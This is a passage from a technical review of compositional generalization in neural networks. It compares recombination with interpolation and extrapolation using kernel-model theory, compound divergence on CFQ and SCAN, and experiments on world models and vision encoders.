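For a given trained model, errors on unseen goals also tended to be larger when the goals' differences from their anchors were unlike those in training. Jung and colleagues calculated these errors by comparing the model's predictions with recorded expert actions, so the errors don't measure how often the robot succeeds.

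### Is the label arbitrary?

The query 1.5 is extrapolation if we describe each input as one number, but recombination if we describe it as an anchor plus a difference, even though the data and the function are the same. A change of coordinates can also turn recombination into extrapolation, as when counting the properties "blue" and "square" gave the blue square a new component. So whether a query is a recombination depends on both the data and how we describe them.

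One objection is that the label "recombination" becomes uninformative, since a suitable description can make almost any query a recombination. Suppose the training inputs are all the numbers above 0 and up to 1, and we describe each input as an anchor times a ratio. The query 1,000 is then 0.5 × 2,000. The anchor 0.5 is a training input, and the ratio 2,000 is familiar because it is the ratio of two training inputs, 0.8 and 0.0004. Every positive number is a recombination in this description, however far it is from the training data.

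A change of coordinates only helps if the function has a simple structure in the new coordinates. For x², a 2,000-fold increase in the input, from 0.0004 to 0.8, multiplies the output by 4 million. Multiplying the output at 0.5, which is 0.25, by the same factor gives 1 million, the correct output at 1,000. For eˣ, the step from 0.0004 to 0.8 multiplies the output by about 2.2, so the same method predicts 3.7 at 1,000, while the true value has 435 digits before the decimal point. The query is a recombination in both cases, but only x² has rank one when we describe inputs by ratios.

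Netanyahu and colleagues give an example where the test is a recombination whether a point is described by its coordinates or by an anchor and a shift. They fill a square tile with random values and make shifted copies of it, in which some outputs change sign. Each coordinate of a test point may be familiar, but an inner-product model that uses the coordinates as factors fails because random values have no low-rank structure. If the point is described by an anchor in one tile and a shift to another, its output is the anchor's output times 1 or −1. A version of their method that learns which points to pair could use this relationship, given a few example pairs to start.

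Some descriptions make the function simple and others don't. Which ones do depends on the function itself, so the choice of description behind the label isn't arbitrary. We can partly check a description by hiding some of the training data and testing whether the description predicts it.

But the training data can't always determine which description to use. Suppose we measure inputs with a ruler that agrees with the ordinary one up to 1 and counts each unit beyond that as half a unit. The query 1.5 becomes 1.25, or 0.625 + 0.625, which is again a familiar anchor plus a familiar difference. The rulers agree on every training input, so if the training outputs follow eˣ, they have rank one on both. The prediction for the query is 4.48 with the ordinary ruler and 3.49 with the other.

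No test on inputs between 0 and 1 can show which ruler is right. We prefer the ordinary ruler because we expect the function to keep the same simple form in ordinary units beyond 1, and we can only base that expectation on knowledge of the problem. Netanyahu and colleagues' method also needs such knowledge, since they assume that the user already has a representation in which differences between inputs are meaningful.

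## How much of a combination is new

A combination of two familiar components has either occurred in training or not, but a new combination of three or more may include some components that have occurred together before. Suppose objects vary in size, colour and shape, and the test case is a large blue square. Each of the training sets below contains large objects, blue objects and squares, but they differ in which pairs of components occur together.

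| Training set | blue and square | large and blue | large and square |
|---|---|---|---|
| the seven other objects | seen | seen | seen |
| the four small objects and the large red circle | seen | new | new |
| the small red circle, small red square, small blue circle and large red circle | new | new | new |

In all three cases, the large blue square is outside the convex hull of the one-hot codes and inside the product set, so neither test distinguishes the training sets.

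The difference matters because the data provide no direct evidence about how the components of an unseen pair interact. The bottom row is a cross layout based on the small red circle, so it determines the value of the large blue square if effects add up, but not if pairs can interact freely. The middle row also determines that value if only colour and shape interact, because the small objects show how they do. The top row determines it even if every pair interacts, as long as the three components have no further effect together. The value of the large blue square is then the sum of the values of the three objects that share two components with it, minus the sum of the values of the three that share one, plus the value of the small red circle.

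### Sums over familiar parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove that a class of models can use only the familiar parts of a new combination. These are *kernel models*, which predict an output from the input's similarity to each training input:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where K measures similarity and training sets the weights aᵢ. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like this under certain conditions.

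Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation *compositionally structured* if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they have in common. One-hot codes joined end to end meet this condition, because their inner product is the number of shared components. An infinitely wide network with random weights, given these codes as input, also produces a compositionally structured representation.

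Their theorem states that the output of such a kernel model is always a sum,

f(x) = Σ f_J(z_J),

where z_J is the part of the input that belongs to a set of factors J. The sum includes only the parts that also occur in some training input. These can be single components, pairs or larger conjunctions, and there is also a constant term. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

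Two inputs that share k components also share k(k − 1)/2 pairs of components, and so on for larger groups. Any similarity measure that depends only on k equals a weighted count of these shared parts, meaning the single components, pairs and larger groups. Each training input therefore affects the output only through the parts it shares with the new input, and a part that no training input contains adds nothing.

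For the large blue square, a model trained on the seven other objects adds up values for three components and three pairs. A model trained on the bottom row of the table adds up values for the three components only. With two factors, the only new part is the pair, so the output for an unseen combination is always a colour term plus a shape term. This limit applies even to kernel models that can fit any training outputs.

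### One task a sum can solve and one it can't

Suppose we sort objects into a left or a right bin, following an instruction to sort either by colour or by shape. There are six colours and six shapes, and three of each belong in each bin. Training leaves out all objects whose colour belongs on the right and whose shape belongs on the left, and these are the test objects. Lippl and Stachenfeld study a task with this structure, which they call context dependence.

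If a task is to sort objects by colour or by shape, as instructed, and the test objects pair colours and shapes in new ways, a sum over familiar parts can solve it. The pair "sort by colour" and "blue" contributes the bin for blue, and the pair "sort by shape" and "square" contributes the bin for squares. The pair "sort by colour" and "square" contributes nothing, because shape is irrelevant under that instruction. Every pair that contributes has occurred in training, and the sum doesn't use the new pairing of colour and shape. If the test instead requires new pairings of an instruction with a colour or shape, the task is no longer conjunction-wise additive.

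Their second task, *transitive equivalence*, has only two factors, the two items to compare. Six items belong to two hidden groups, {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and the model has to decide whether the two items it is given are in the same group. If A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C.

Suppose the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all missing from training. The model's output for each is a value for the first item plus a value for the second, so

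f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides add up the same four values. The pairs on the left match and those on the right don't, so no cut-off can separate them. Yet transitivity determines all four answers, provided the training pairs link the items within each group and show that the groups differ.

A model can solve a similar task about order, deciding whether A ranks above C, by subtracting a value for the second item from a value for the first. The result is a sum of two terms, one for each item. Both tasks test new pairs of familiar items, so the novelty of the pairs doesn't explain why only one task is solvable.

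### Memorization leak

A model can also fail at a task that a sum could solve. In one example, each input is a pair of symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the correct output is the sum of the two numbers. The training set contains every pair that includes a 0, so the training pairs form a cross layout.

The model can store the fact that 3 and 0 make 3 either in the value for the component 3 or in the value for the pair (3, 0). Training by gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights, which splits the amount between the two in proportion to their *salience*, a measure of how strongly the representation encodes each part. In the example, each single component has a salience of 0.4 and the pair has 0.2, so the component 3 gets 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds, of the amount.

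On the training pairs, the model gets two-thirds of the sum from the two numbers and the rest from a value learned for that pair, so its answers are correct. The pair (3, 4) is new and has no value of its own, so the model returns two-thirds of 7, or about 4.67. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

For a wider family of addition tasks, they prove that the output on unseen pairs is the correct sum multiplied by

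m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the salience of a single component and p is the number of values that occur in training with every other value. With S = 0.4, raising p from 1 to 3 raises m from 0.67 to 0.86. If the representation encodes only single components, S is 0.5 and m is 1, so nothing leaks.

The formula doesn't depend on which values occur with all the others. If those values are −1 and 1, the largest sum in training is 5, so the correct answer for the test pair (3, 3), which is 6, is outside the training range. If they are −4 and 4, training includes a sum of 8, so 6 is inside the range. With S = 0.4, the model returns 4.8 in both cases. Recombining the inputs can therefore require either interpolation or extrapolation of the output, but this model's error is the same either way.

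Lippl and Stachenfeld looked for the same pattern in deep networks. They trained convolutional networks on 20,000 images of paired handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on 40,000 images of paired CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit or photograph category stood for a number. On unseen pairs, the average outputs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small, as the theory predicts. This shrinkage was weaker when more values had been paired with all the others in training.

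Placing the two images farther apart also reduced the compression, though only slightly for vision transformers. In the convolutional networks, the greater distance made the internal representation less specific to the pair. Whether the correct sums stayed within the training range had no systematic effect, except when four values occurred with all the others. In that case, the outputs were more compressed when the test also required sums outside the range.

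### Shortcut bias

The other failure occurs in the sorting task. In its hardest version, the training data leave out all nine combinations of a right-bin colour with a left-bin shape, so 27 of the 36 colour–shape pairs remain. Of these 27, 18 belong in the left bin when the instruction is to sort by colour, and 18 belong in the right bin when it is to sort by shape. The instruction alone therefore predicts two-thirds of the training answers.

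This shortcut is always wrong in the test, because the remaining objects all have a colour that belongs on the right and a shape that belongs on the left. A kernel model can fit the training data perfectly by using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions. The kernel models got either every test case right or every one wrong. In the hardest version, they succeeded only if their representation encoded pairs of components strongly relative to single components.

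If the training data leave out only four colour–shape pairs, the instruction predicts 18 of 32 answers, or 56%, and a much wider range of kernel models succeeds. Deep networks followed a similar pattern, doing better than chance when one or four pairs were missing but worse than chance when nine were. Each test case combines the same familiar and unfamiliar parts in all three versions, so the number of new parts can't explain the change.

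The theory predicts the pattern of the deep networks' errors but doesn't bound their size. It also assumes that all colours are equally similar and that every input has the same number of factors. Neither assumption suits sentences, which contain words with related uses and vary in length.

### Counting the parts of sentences

Testing whether a sentence falls inside the convex hull of the training data requires coordinates for sentences, and there is no natural choice. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, compare the frequencies of sentence parts instead. They generate each sentence by applying a series of rules. An *atom* is a single rule, such as one that introduces a verb, and a *compound* is a combination of rules.

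For frequencies p_k in the training set and q_k in the test set, the Chernoff coefficient is

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

The coefficient equals 1 if the frequencies in the two sets are identical and 0 if the sets have no parts in common. The *divergence* is 1 minus the coefficient. Keysers and colleagues use α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. With the lower value, whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

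Suppose the training pictures are half red circles and half blue squares, while the test pictures are half red squares and half blue circles. Each colour and each shape makes up the same share of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No colour-shape pair occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

Now suppose red squares and blue circles make up a share s of the training pictures, in equal numbers, and red circles and blue squares make up the rest. The atom divergence is still 0, and the compound divergence is 1 − s^0.1. A share of just 1% lowers the compound divergence from 1 to 0.37, but with α = 0.5 it would still be 0.90.

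Keysers and colleagues also built CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies. The model has to translate each question into a database query. They split the data to make compound divergence as large as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02, and reached a compound divergence of about 0.7.

How new a test set is depends on the size of the combinations being compared. A simpler split of CFQ allows no query pattern to occur in both training and test. Every test pattern is then new, but the compound divergence is only 0.008, because the smaller combinations inside the patterns are nearly as common in training as in the test.

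The three networks tested in 2019 did well on random splits and badly on the high-divergence ones.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, high divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. The ratio of sentence or query lengths in the training and test sets explained only 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the negative correlation between compound divergence and accuracy also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalization.

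The measure depends on what counts as a compound, so the same split can get different scores under different definitions. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) defines compounds by the target query alone, which allows the use of datasets that people wrote without a set of rules.

### One unfamiliar structure can be enough

Compound divergence describes a whole split, so it can't identify which test sentences will be difficult. In *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022) look at each test case separately. They fine-tuned four language models on five datasets in which no test program occurs in training. The four models were either all right or all wrong on 75% to 87% of test cases, far more often than if their errors had been independent. Difficulty therefore seems to depend mostly on the test case and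 the training data.

"Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard" represents the program that the model has to write as a graph, with links from each function to its arguments and between neighbouring arguments. A *local structure* is a connected part of this graph with two to four symbols. The paper predicts that a test case will be hard if its program contains a local structure that is absent from training and unlike any structure seen there.

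Two structures count as similar if they differ in only one symbol and the two symbols have occurred in similar contexts. In one example, "exists" and "most" have occurred inside the same functions, for a score of 100%, but share only one of two arguments, for a score of 50%. Their similarity is the average, 75%. The predicted easiness of a whole program is

easiness = min over its structures of (max similarity to a seen structure).

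The maximum gives the closest seen match for each structure, and the minimum gives the worst of these matches. A long program can therefore be hard even if almost all of its parts are familiar.

To evaluate the rule, Bogin and colleagues paired test cases that most of the models got right with ones that most got wrong. With the best structure size for each dataset, the rule ranked the case most models got right as easier in 78% to 93% of pairs. Program length did no better than guessing, which gives 50%. On the two datasets with enough splits to compare, average easiness, calculated with two-symbol structures, correlated with accuracy at 0.79 and 0.84. Compound divergence based on target programs reached 0.36 and 0.60.

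They also built splits to test the explanation directly. On COVR, a dataset of questions about images, average accuracy was 95% when the split held out whole program templates. It fell to 20% when the split held out a function-argument pair and all similar pairs, but was 93% when it held out only half of the similar pairs. So a new pair was usually easy if similar pairs had appeared in training. The kernel theory can't express this because it treats all unequal components alike.

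### When more divergence goes with better results

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that accuracy rose with compound divergence instead of falling. They trained small transformers on variants of SCAN in which "jump" appears only as a one-word command, then tested them on longer commands containing "jump". Accuracy was 3% when the training set included ten extra nonsense verbs that behave like "walk" and "run", and 93% when it included ninety, although the training sets were about the same size.

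The extra verbs occur in the training data but not in the test data, which increases both atom and compound divergence. If they make up half of the training data, the frequencies of the other compounds there halve, which lowers the Chernoff coefficient by about 7% at α = 0.1. In these experiments, the correlation between compound divergence and accuracy was +0.94.

The results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Keysers and colleagues compared splits of the same dataset and kept the atom frequencies similar. Moisio and colleagues changed the dataset, so atom divergence rose as well. Compound divergence can therefore rank splits of one dataset by difficulty but be misleading when we compare different datasets.

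Bogin and colleagues' rule probably doesn't account for the effect of the extra verbs either. It depends only on the most similar structure in training, and "walk" and "run" already provide similar commands without any nonsense verbs. The number of similar examples also seems to matter.

The same happened with larger structures. In COGS, a dataset that pairs sentences with logical descriptions of their meaning, prepositional phrases occur only in objects during training, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat", but the test puts them in subjects. Moisio and colleagues still kept them out of subjects in training, but added other kinds of noun phrase, such as "a big dog" and "a mouse that walked", along with new verb tenses. Accuracy on the test rose from 1.7% to 73.3%, and adding two artificial kinds of phrase raised it to 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the original kinds made no difference.

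Researchers disagree about whether such a test is reasonable. Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fair training set must show every step of the task with every kind of input that step can receive, which resembles the coverage condition in Li's theory. By that standard, the COGS test is unfair, because no subject in the training data contains a prepositional phrase. Moisio and colleagues consider this standard too strict, since people understand sentences whose subjects have a form they have never seen before.

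### Newer language models

Language models now do much better on the CFQ splits than the networks of 2019 did. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on each benchmark, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded fully correct answers. The table shows accuracy before and after the reinforcement learning. GeoQuery contains questions about geography.

| Test | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
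|---|---|---|
| CFQ, average of three high-divergence splits | 81.1% → 83.1% | 78.7% → 80.5% |
| COGS | 81.1% → 83.9% | 82.1% → 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 50.4% → 52.5% | 73.7% → 75.3% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2% → 45.9% | 28.2% → 32.1% |
| SCAN, longer commands | 11.9% → 18.5% | 18.4% → 22.7% |

The improvement since 2019 isn't clear evidence of better recombination, because the CFQ splits control which compounds occur in the fine-tuning data but not in the pretraining data. Some test compounds may have appeared in pretraining, either in other text or in CFQ itself, which has been public for years. The low scores on longer commands and queries show that these models still have difficulty recombining components at greater lengths, but they don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

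Reinforcement learning mostly helped the Llama model choose answers it could already produce. In a test on longer SCAN commands, its first answer was correct 11.0% of the time before reinforcement learning and 18.6% after. With ten attempts per command, at least one was correct for 23.8% of commands both before and after.

Researchers also test language models by putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models. *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025) found that performance fell as more of the test cases required combinations missing from the examples. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) proposes having a model write a program that generates the dataset, then using the complexity of the program's rules to estimate how well the model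 has recognized the structure. This method avoids dividing the data.

Another approach is to divide a new task so that each part is familiar. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes a task as *locally in-distribution* if the whole is new but every call to the language model is familiar. In their system, the model writes code that splits a long text and sends the pieces to further calls. After training on short tasks, the system handled versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the language model on its own improved less.

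Zhang and colleagues attribute the model's success to each call being "locally in-distribution". A text-labelling task supports this explanation, since accuracy on the separate pieces was similarly high for short and long texts. But they count an input as in-distribution if the model can reasonably respond to it, whether or not it resembles the training data. A successful call is then in-distribution almost by definition, so the term explains less about success than it first seems to.

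### Does a graded measure replace the labels?

Combinations range in novelty from those already seen to those with a new component. The hull test on one-hot codes and the product set each treat all new combinations of familiar components as a single class. A graded measure refines their labels by splitting that class, but it shares one of their problems, because it also depends on how we divide inputs into parts.

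The grade alone doesn't predict success either. Suppose a model is trained on seven of the eight inputs in the parity problem with three binary digits. Every pair of digits in the missing input is then familiar, which is the least novelty a new combination of three components can have. But each of those pairs has occurred only once, with the opposite answer, and each single digit has occurred three times, twice with the opposite answer. A kernel model that adds up values for these parts therefore tends towards the wrong answer. In the cross layout, all the test pairs can be new, yet a model that represents only single components will still add correctly.

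Grades are more useful when the task stays the same and we want to choose better training data. Bogin and colleagues built training sets by repeatedly adding an example with a local structure that the set still lacked. At the same training budget, this matched or beat random selection in almost every comparison on three datasets. Two-way labels can't be used to choose examples this way because every unseen combination of familiar components gets the same label.

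## Experiments that separate recombination from interpolation and extrapolation

People usually expect a model to do well in a gap inside the range of its data and badly outside that range. If recombination is a form of either interpolation or extrapolation, trained networks should handle new combinations as well or as badly as they handle other examples of that form.

| If recombination is | then new combinations should | and, with every component familiar, the choice of seen combinations should |
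|---|---|---|
| extrapolation | fail when tests beyond the range fail | matter little, as long as the test cases stay outside the training data |
| interpolation | succeed when gaps within the range succeed | matter little |
| a third kind of problem | sometimes succeed where out-of-range tests fail, or fail where the data surround the test case | often decide the result |

A single failure on new combinations is consistent with the first and third rows, and a single success with the second and third. To tell the rows apart, an experiment must either give one network more than one kind of test or train several networks on the same components in different combinations.

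Much of the earlier research was narrower and tested whether networks recombine better if they encode each factor separately, in a *disentangled* representation. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the mixed results. Montero and colleagues, for example, concluded in 2021 and 2022 that the ability to recombine can be largely independent of how disentangled a representation is. Studies also differed in how they split combinations between training and testing. According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), Schott and colleagues (2022) trained on a random 70% of all combinations, while Mahajan and colleagues required only that every component occur in training. A network could pass the first kind of test and fail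 the second, so a result on "unseen combinations" means little unless the split is reported.

### Passing one test and failing the other

Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, tested the same kinds of network on both recombination and out-of-range inputs. The networks, with about 10,000 parameters each, learned to predict the motion of charged particles that interact through an electromagnetic field. In the recombination test, the particles had a new mix of charges, each of which had appeared in training. In the out-of-range test, the charge had the opposite sign from any in the training data.

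Three network designs were evaluated on both tests. The unstructured network had no built-in physics. In the non-factored network, particles interacted only through the field and all followed the same learned law, but an unrestricted subnetwork determined how charge affected that law. The factored network multiplied a learned function by the charge.

| Network | New mix of charges: episodes with the right direction of rotation | Flipped sign: successful training runs on a ring | Flipped sign: successful training runs on a grid |
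|---|---|---|---|
| unstructured | 47% | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| non-factored | 90% | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| factored | 98% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The non-factored network handled the new mix and failed the sign flip, which is the pattern in the third row of predictions. (Its exact score was 0.896. Wang and colleagues count this as a pass, although they had set the threshold at 0.90. The unstructured network was at chance, so the difference between the two designs doesn't depend on the threshold.)

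Wang and colleagues explain the success by *locality*. The non-factored network computes each particle's motion by applying one law to that particle's charge and the field around it. When a positive and a negative particle first appear together, the scene is new, but the law receives a charge and a field strength for each particle that it has received before. A charge with a new sign gives the law an unfamiliar input, so sharing the law among particles doesn't help.

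Wang and colleagues require each charge and each field amplitude to be familiar, but the explanation also requires the combination of inputs that the law receives to be familiar. If positive particles had appeared only in weak fields, a positive particle in a strong field would be a new combination for the law. Locality would then only have moved the recombination problem from the scene to the particle.

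The factored network shows that being out of range doesn't guarantee failure either. It assumes that the rule for the system's motion has the form

G(z; θ) = θ g(z) + h(z),

where z is the state of the system, θ is the charge, and g and h are learned. If both are right, the network can predict the motion for any θ, at least in states like those it has seen. Training at a single charge reveals only one weighted sum of g and h, so the design also has to settle which terms the charge multiplies.

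With that structure, the range of the training data made no visible difference. The next table shows errors after 1,000 steps on the ring, scaled by the variance of the true trajectory.

| Size of charge in training | Error at 1.5 | Error at 2.0 | Error at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The errors in the first two rows are nearly equal, even though a charge of 1.5 is outside the training range in the first and part of the training data in the second. Distance from the training values therefore isn't the reason these long predictions are not very accurate. In a simulated fluid, a factored network trained with gravity at 1.0 had an error of 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹ when gravity was 1.5, compared with 1.06 for a network without the factored form.

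The advantage disappeared when a parameter affected the physics in a way the design didn't provide for. When Wang and colleagues changed the width of the particles, which appears inside a Gaussian function, the error rose to 111 times its normal level. A network given the missing formula had 1.4 times the normal error.

Locality may not fully explain the recombination result. The unstructured network lacks the shared particle law, but it also lacks the field and the energy function that the other two have. Wang and colleagues decided before the experiment to attribute success on new mixes to locality, and they acknowledge that a single comparison of this kind can't identify a mechanism with certainty.

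### When objects touch

If locality is the explanation, recombination should get harder when the outcome for one object depends on many factors at once. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) provides evidence on this from *world models*, which are networks that predict how an environment changes after an action. A planner can use these predictions to try out actions in simulation.

The models train on recordings of an expert performing one of four tasks and are then tested on a variant of that task, with eight variants in total. In Push-T, for example, the expert pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, while in the variant Avoid-T the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. Nam and colleagues checked statistically that each factor of the state and each action stayed within its training distribution, so the variants lie in or very near the product set. However, the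 variants combine states and actions in ways that are rare or absent in the recordings.

Some of the models received the true positions of the objects instead of pictures, which removes any difficulty with vision. In the four variants where the agent moves freely, such as Avoid-T, planning with these models worked at least as well as on the original task. In the four that require precise contact, such as pulling a peg out of a box after training on insertion, planning got worse and prediction errors grew much more, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

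Nam and colleagues describe a simple case in which a world model can handle new combinations. Let u_k be the part of the state and action that affects the next value of factor k. The model needs

test support of u_k ⊆ training support of u_k for every k,

even if the complete combinations are new. For an agent in open space, the next horizontal position depends on the current one and the horizontal part of the action. The block can be anywhere. During a push, the block's next position depends on where the agent touches it, the block's angle and the direction of the push, so a new combination of these is new to the mechanism that predicts the block. The condition also assumes that the model has learned each mechanism correctly and that the test doesn't introduce a new kind of interaction.

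Both groups of variants have familiar components in unfamiliar combinations, so the different results favour the third row of predictions. But the free-movement variants may just be easier. Avoid-T requires only navigation, while Push-T also requires pushing, and many paths lead to a corner. Contact also magnifies small errors, whether or not the combination is new. To separate these explanations, one could train a model on the contact variants and measure the remaining error.

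One contact variant, Cube-Diagonal, is arguably not recombination. In it, a robot grips a cube by opposite edges instead of parallel faces. The gripper's angle and the cube's angle are each familiar, but the angle between them is new. If contact depends on the angle between them, it is natural to treat that angle as a factor, and the test case then contains a new component.

The recordings pose a further problem, because an expert tends to do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose the expert in Push-T always moves towards the block when it is far away. A model that ignores the action and predicts that the agent will get closer to the block then makes no errors in training. In symbols, if the expert's action in state z is π(z) and the true next state is T(z, a), the predictor

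T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

fits the recordings perfectly, whatever action a the planner asks about. The training data don't determine what happens when the agent moves away.

Nam and colleagues looked for this shortcut by keeping the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was most uniform. This fits the shortcut explanation, although a small change doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong.

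Whether a model succeeds at recombination can also depend on the measure. In one task, an agent crosses between two rooms through a narrow gap, and in a variant it follows a different route through familiar positions. The models that work from pictures predicted the variant better than the original task but planned worse on it. The pictures were familiar, so their appearance can't explain the worse planning. Nam and colleagues suggest that the learned representation distorts differences between positions that matter for planning.

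### A hole in the middle of the data

The experiments of Liang and colleagues more directly challenge the view that recombination is interpolation. Their network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a blurred spot at that position. In one version, the training positions form a square ring with a large hole in the centre. In another, they leave out a corner. In both versions, every value of x and every value of y occurs in training.

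If the input is just the two coordinates, the central hole is inside both the convex hull of the training points and the product set. The network still failed there, except near the edge of the hole. It also failed when separate groups of units encoded x and y, so a disentangled input wasn't enough.

The failures had a pattern. Asked for a spot in the hole, the network drew several spots, some at the right horizontal position and some at the right vertical one. The output was approximately

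D(x, y) ≈ D(x, average y) + D(average x, y),

where D is the drawing and the averages are taken over the training inputs. The network was overlaying what it had learned to draw for that x and for that y.

This is close to the sum over familiar parts that Lippl and Stachenfeld derived for kernel models. A sum is the wrong rule here because the brightness of a pixel at (u, v) is the product of two terms, one that depends on the distance from u to x and one that depends on the distance from v to y. Adding the terms gives a vertical and a horizontal band instead of a single spot where the bands cross. A product has rank one, so in principle three seen positions determine the fourth, but a pixel in the middle of the hole is almost black in every training picture, so the calculation would divide one tiny number by another.

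This kind of failure also occurs outside recombination. When Liang and colleagues trained networks on rotated handwritten digits, the networks overlaid memorized pictures for missing angles, both in gaps within the range of training angles and beyond its ends. The table of predictions is based on the assumption that gaps within the range are easy, which was wrong for these networks.

Two changes made the network produce the spots correctly. One gave each value of x and of y its own picture-sized grid of weights and penalized complicated grids. This pushed the grids towards low rank, and they developed stripes aligned with the coordinates. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. With them, it could fill in a missing corner as well as a central hole.

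Liang and colleagues also changed the training data, adding pictures of a single vertical or horizontal stripe, each of which shows one coordinate by itself. A network trained only on stripes drew a cross when asked for a new pair of coordinates. After it had also seen some spots, all outside the missing region, it drew proper spots inside that region. The network learned what each coordinate contributes from the stripes and learned to keep only the intersection from the spots.

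With spots alone, the number of pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the picture's width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many, but with stripes and spots the number grew only in proportion to the width.

The missing region stayed the same while the results changed, as predicted in the third row of the table. However, a stripe is a new type of picture, with a special code for the missing coordinate, and not just another combination of familiar coordinates. The improvement therefore doesn't show what a better choice of spots alone could achieve. The networks were also small and the task was artificial. Liang and colleagues leave open whether large image generators behave the same way.

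### More pictures or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied how many combinations a network sees in training. They took two factors, such as colour and shape, with n values each, and let each value occur in k combinations. The network sees nk of the n² combinations and has to name both values in pictures of the rest.

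With three values per factor and two combinations per value, a standard image network was almost perfect on seen combinations and much worse on new ones. Digit recognition, for example, fell by about 78%, which left it below the accuracy of guessing among three digits. This suggests that the network made systematic errors and wasn't just guessing. A likely reason is that each colour appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so the network could learn to rule out the third. Doing so causes no errors in training, but in the test the third digit is always the correct one.

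Training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations didn't help much, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80% lower than on seen ones. But in this experiment each value appeared in only one combination. If red things are always circles, blue things always squares and green things always triangles, a network can work out both labels from the colour alone. It will then be right on every training picture, however many there are, and wrong about every shape in the test. Because these training data don't determine the answers for new combinations, the experiment is a poor test of whether more data would help when they do.

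Uselis and colleagues provided better evidence by keeping the number of values fixed and raising the share of combinations that the network saw.

| Share of combinations seen | What the network had learned | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | features that often didn't distinguish the values | about chance |
| 25–75% | features from which a classifier could read off every value | 60–80% |
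| over 75% | features close to a sum of a colour part and a shape part | over 90% on most datasets |

One could not have predicted this rise from either the product set or the hull of the one-hot codes. Accuracy also improved as the number of values grew, with each value missing only one combination. That comparison is harder to interpret because the share of seen combinations also grew, from 67% with three values to 90% with ten.

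The middle row of the table shows that a classifier trained on some combinations of colour and shape sometimes failed on others, even though the features contained all the information about both. When the features are the sum of a colour part and a shape part, what a classifier learns about shape from one colour carries over to the rest.

Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exact sums of sufficiently independent parts, seeing each value in two combinations can be enough to generalise to unseen combinations. The seen combinations also have to be linked. Suppose red and blue occur only with circles and squares, while green and yellow occur only with triangles and stars. Every value occurs in two combinations, but a linear classifier can still use colour to narrow the shape to two candidates, which works for everything in training and fails on a red triangle.

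They also tested networks that others had trained on large image collections, including CLIP and DINOv2. When the parts were estimated from two combinations per value, the best networks classified some factors with over 90% accuracy, but none was perfect on every factor. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes. The pretrained networks beat those trained from scratch and still improved with more combinations. As with the CFQ splits, some of their advantage may come from test combinations that appeared in their pretraining data.

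For networks trained from scratch, Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each by its accuracy on the test set, to give the networks every chance to succeed. This choice makes the failures more convincing, but the successes may look better than they would in practice.

### Do the features have to add up?

In their 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues argue that additive features are not just helpful but necessary. They consider a fixed encoder, which turns each picture into a vector, and linear classifiers that read each factor from that vector. They require three things:

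- The classifiers must be able to represent every combination.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations must be right on all combinations.
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every picture.

They prove that, for factors with two values and a standard training method, the vector for a combination must then be a sum of one part per factor. Switching one factor's value must also change the vector in a direction at right angles to the change from switching any other factor. The permitted training sets can be either crosses or all sets just larger than half of the total.

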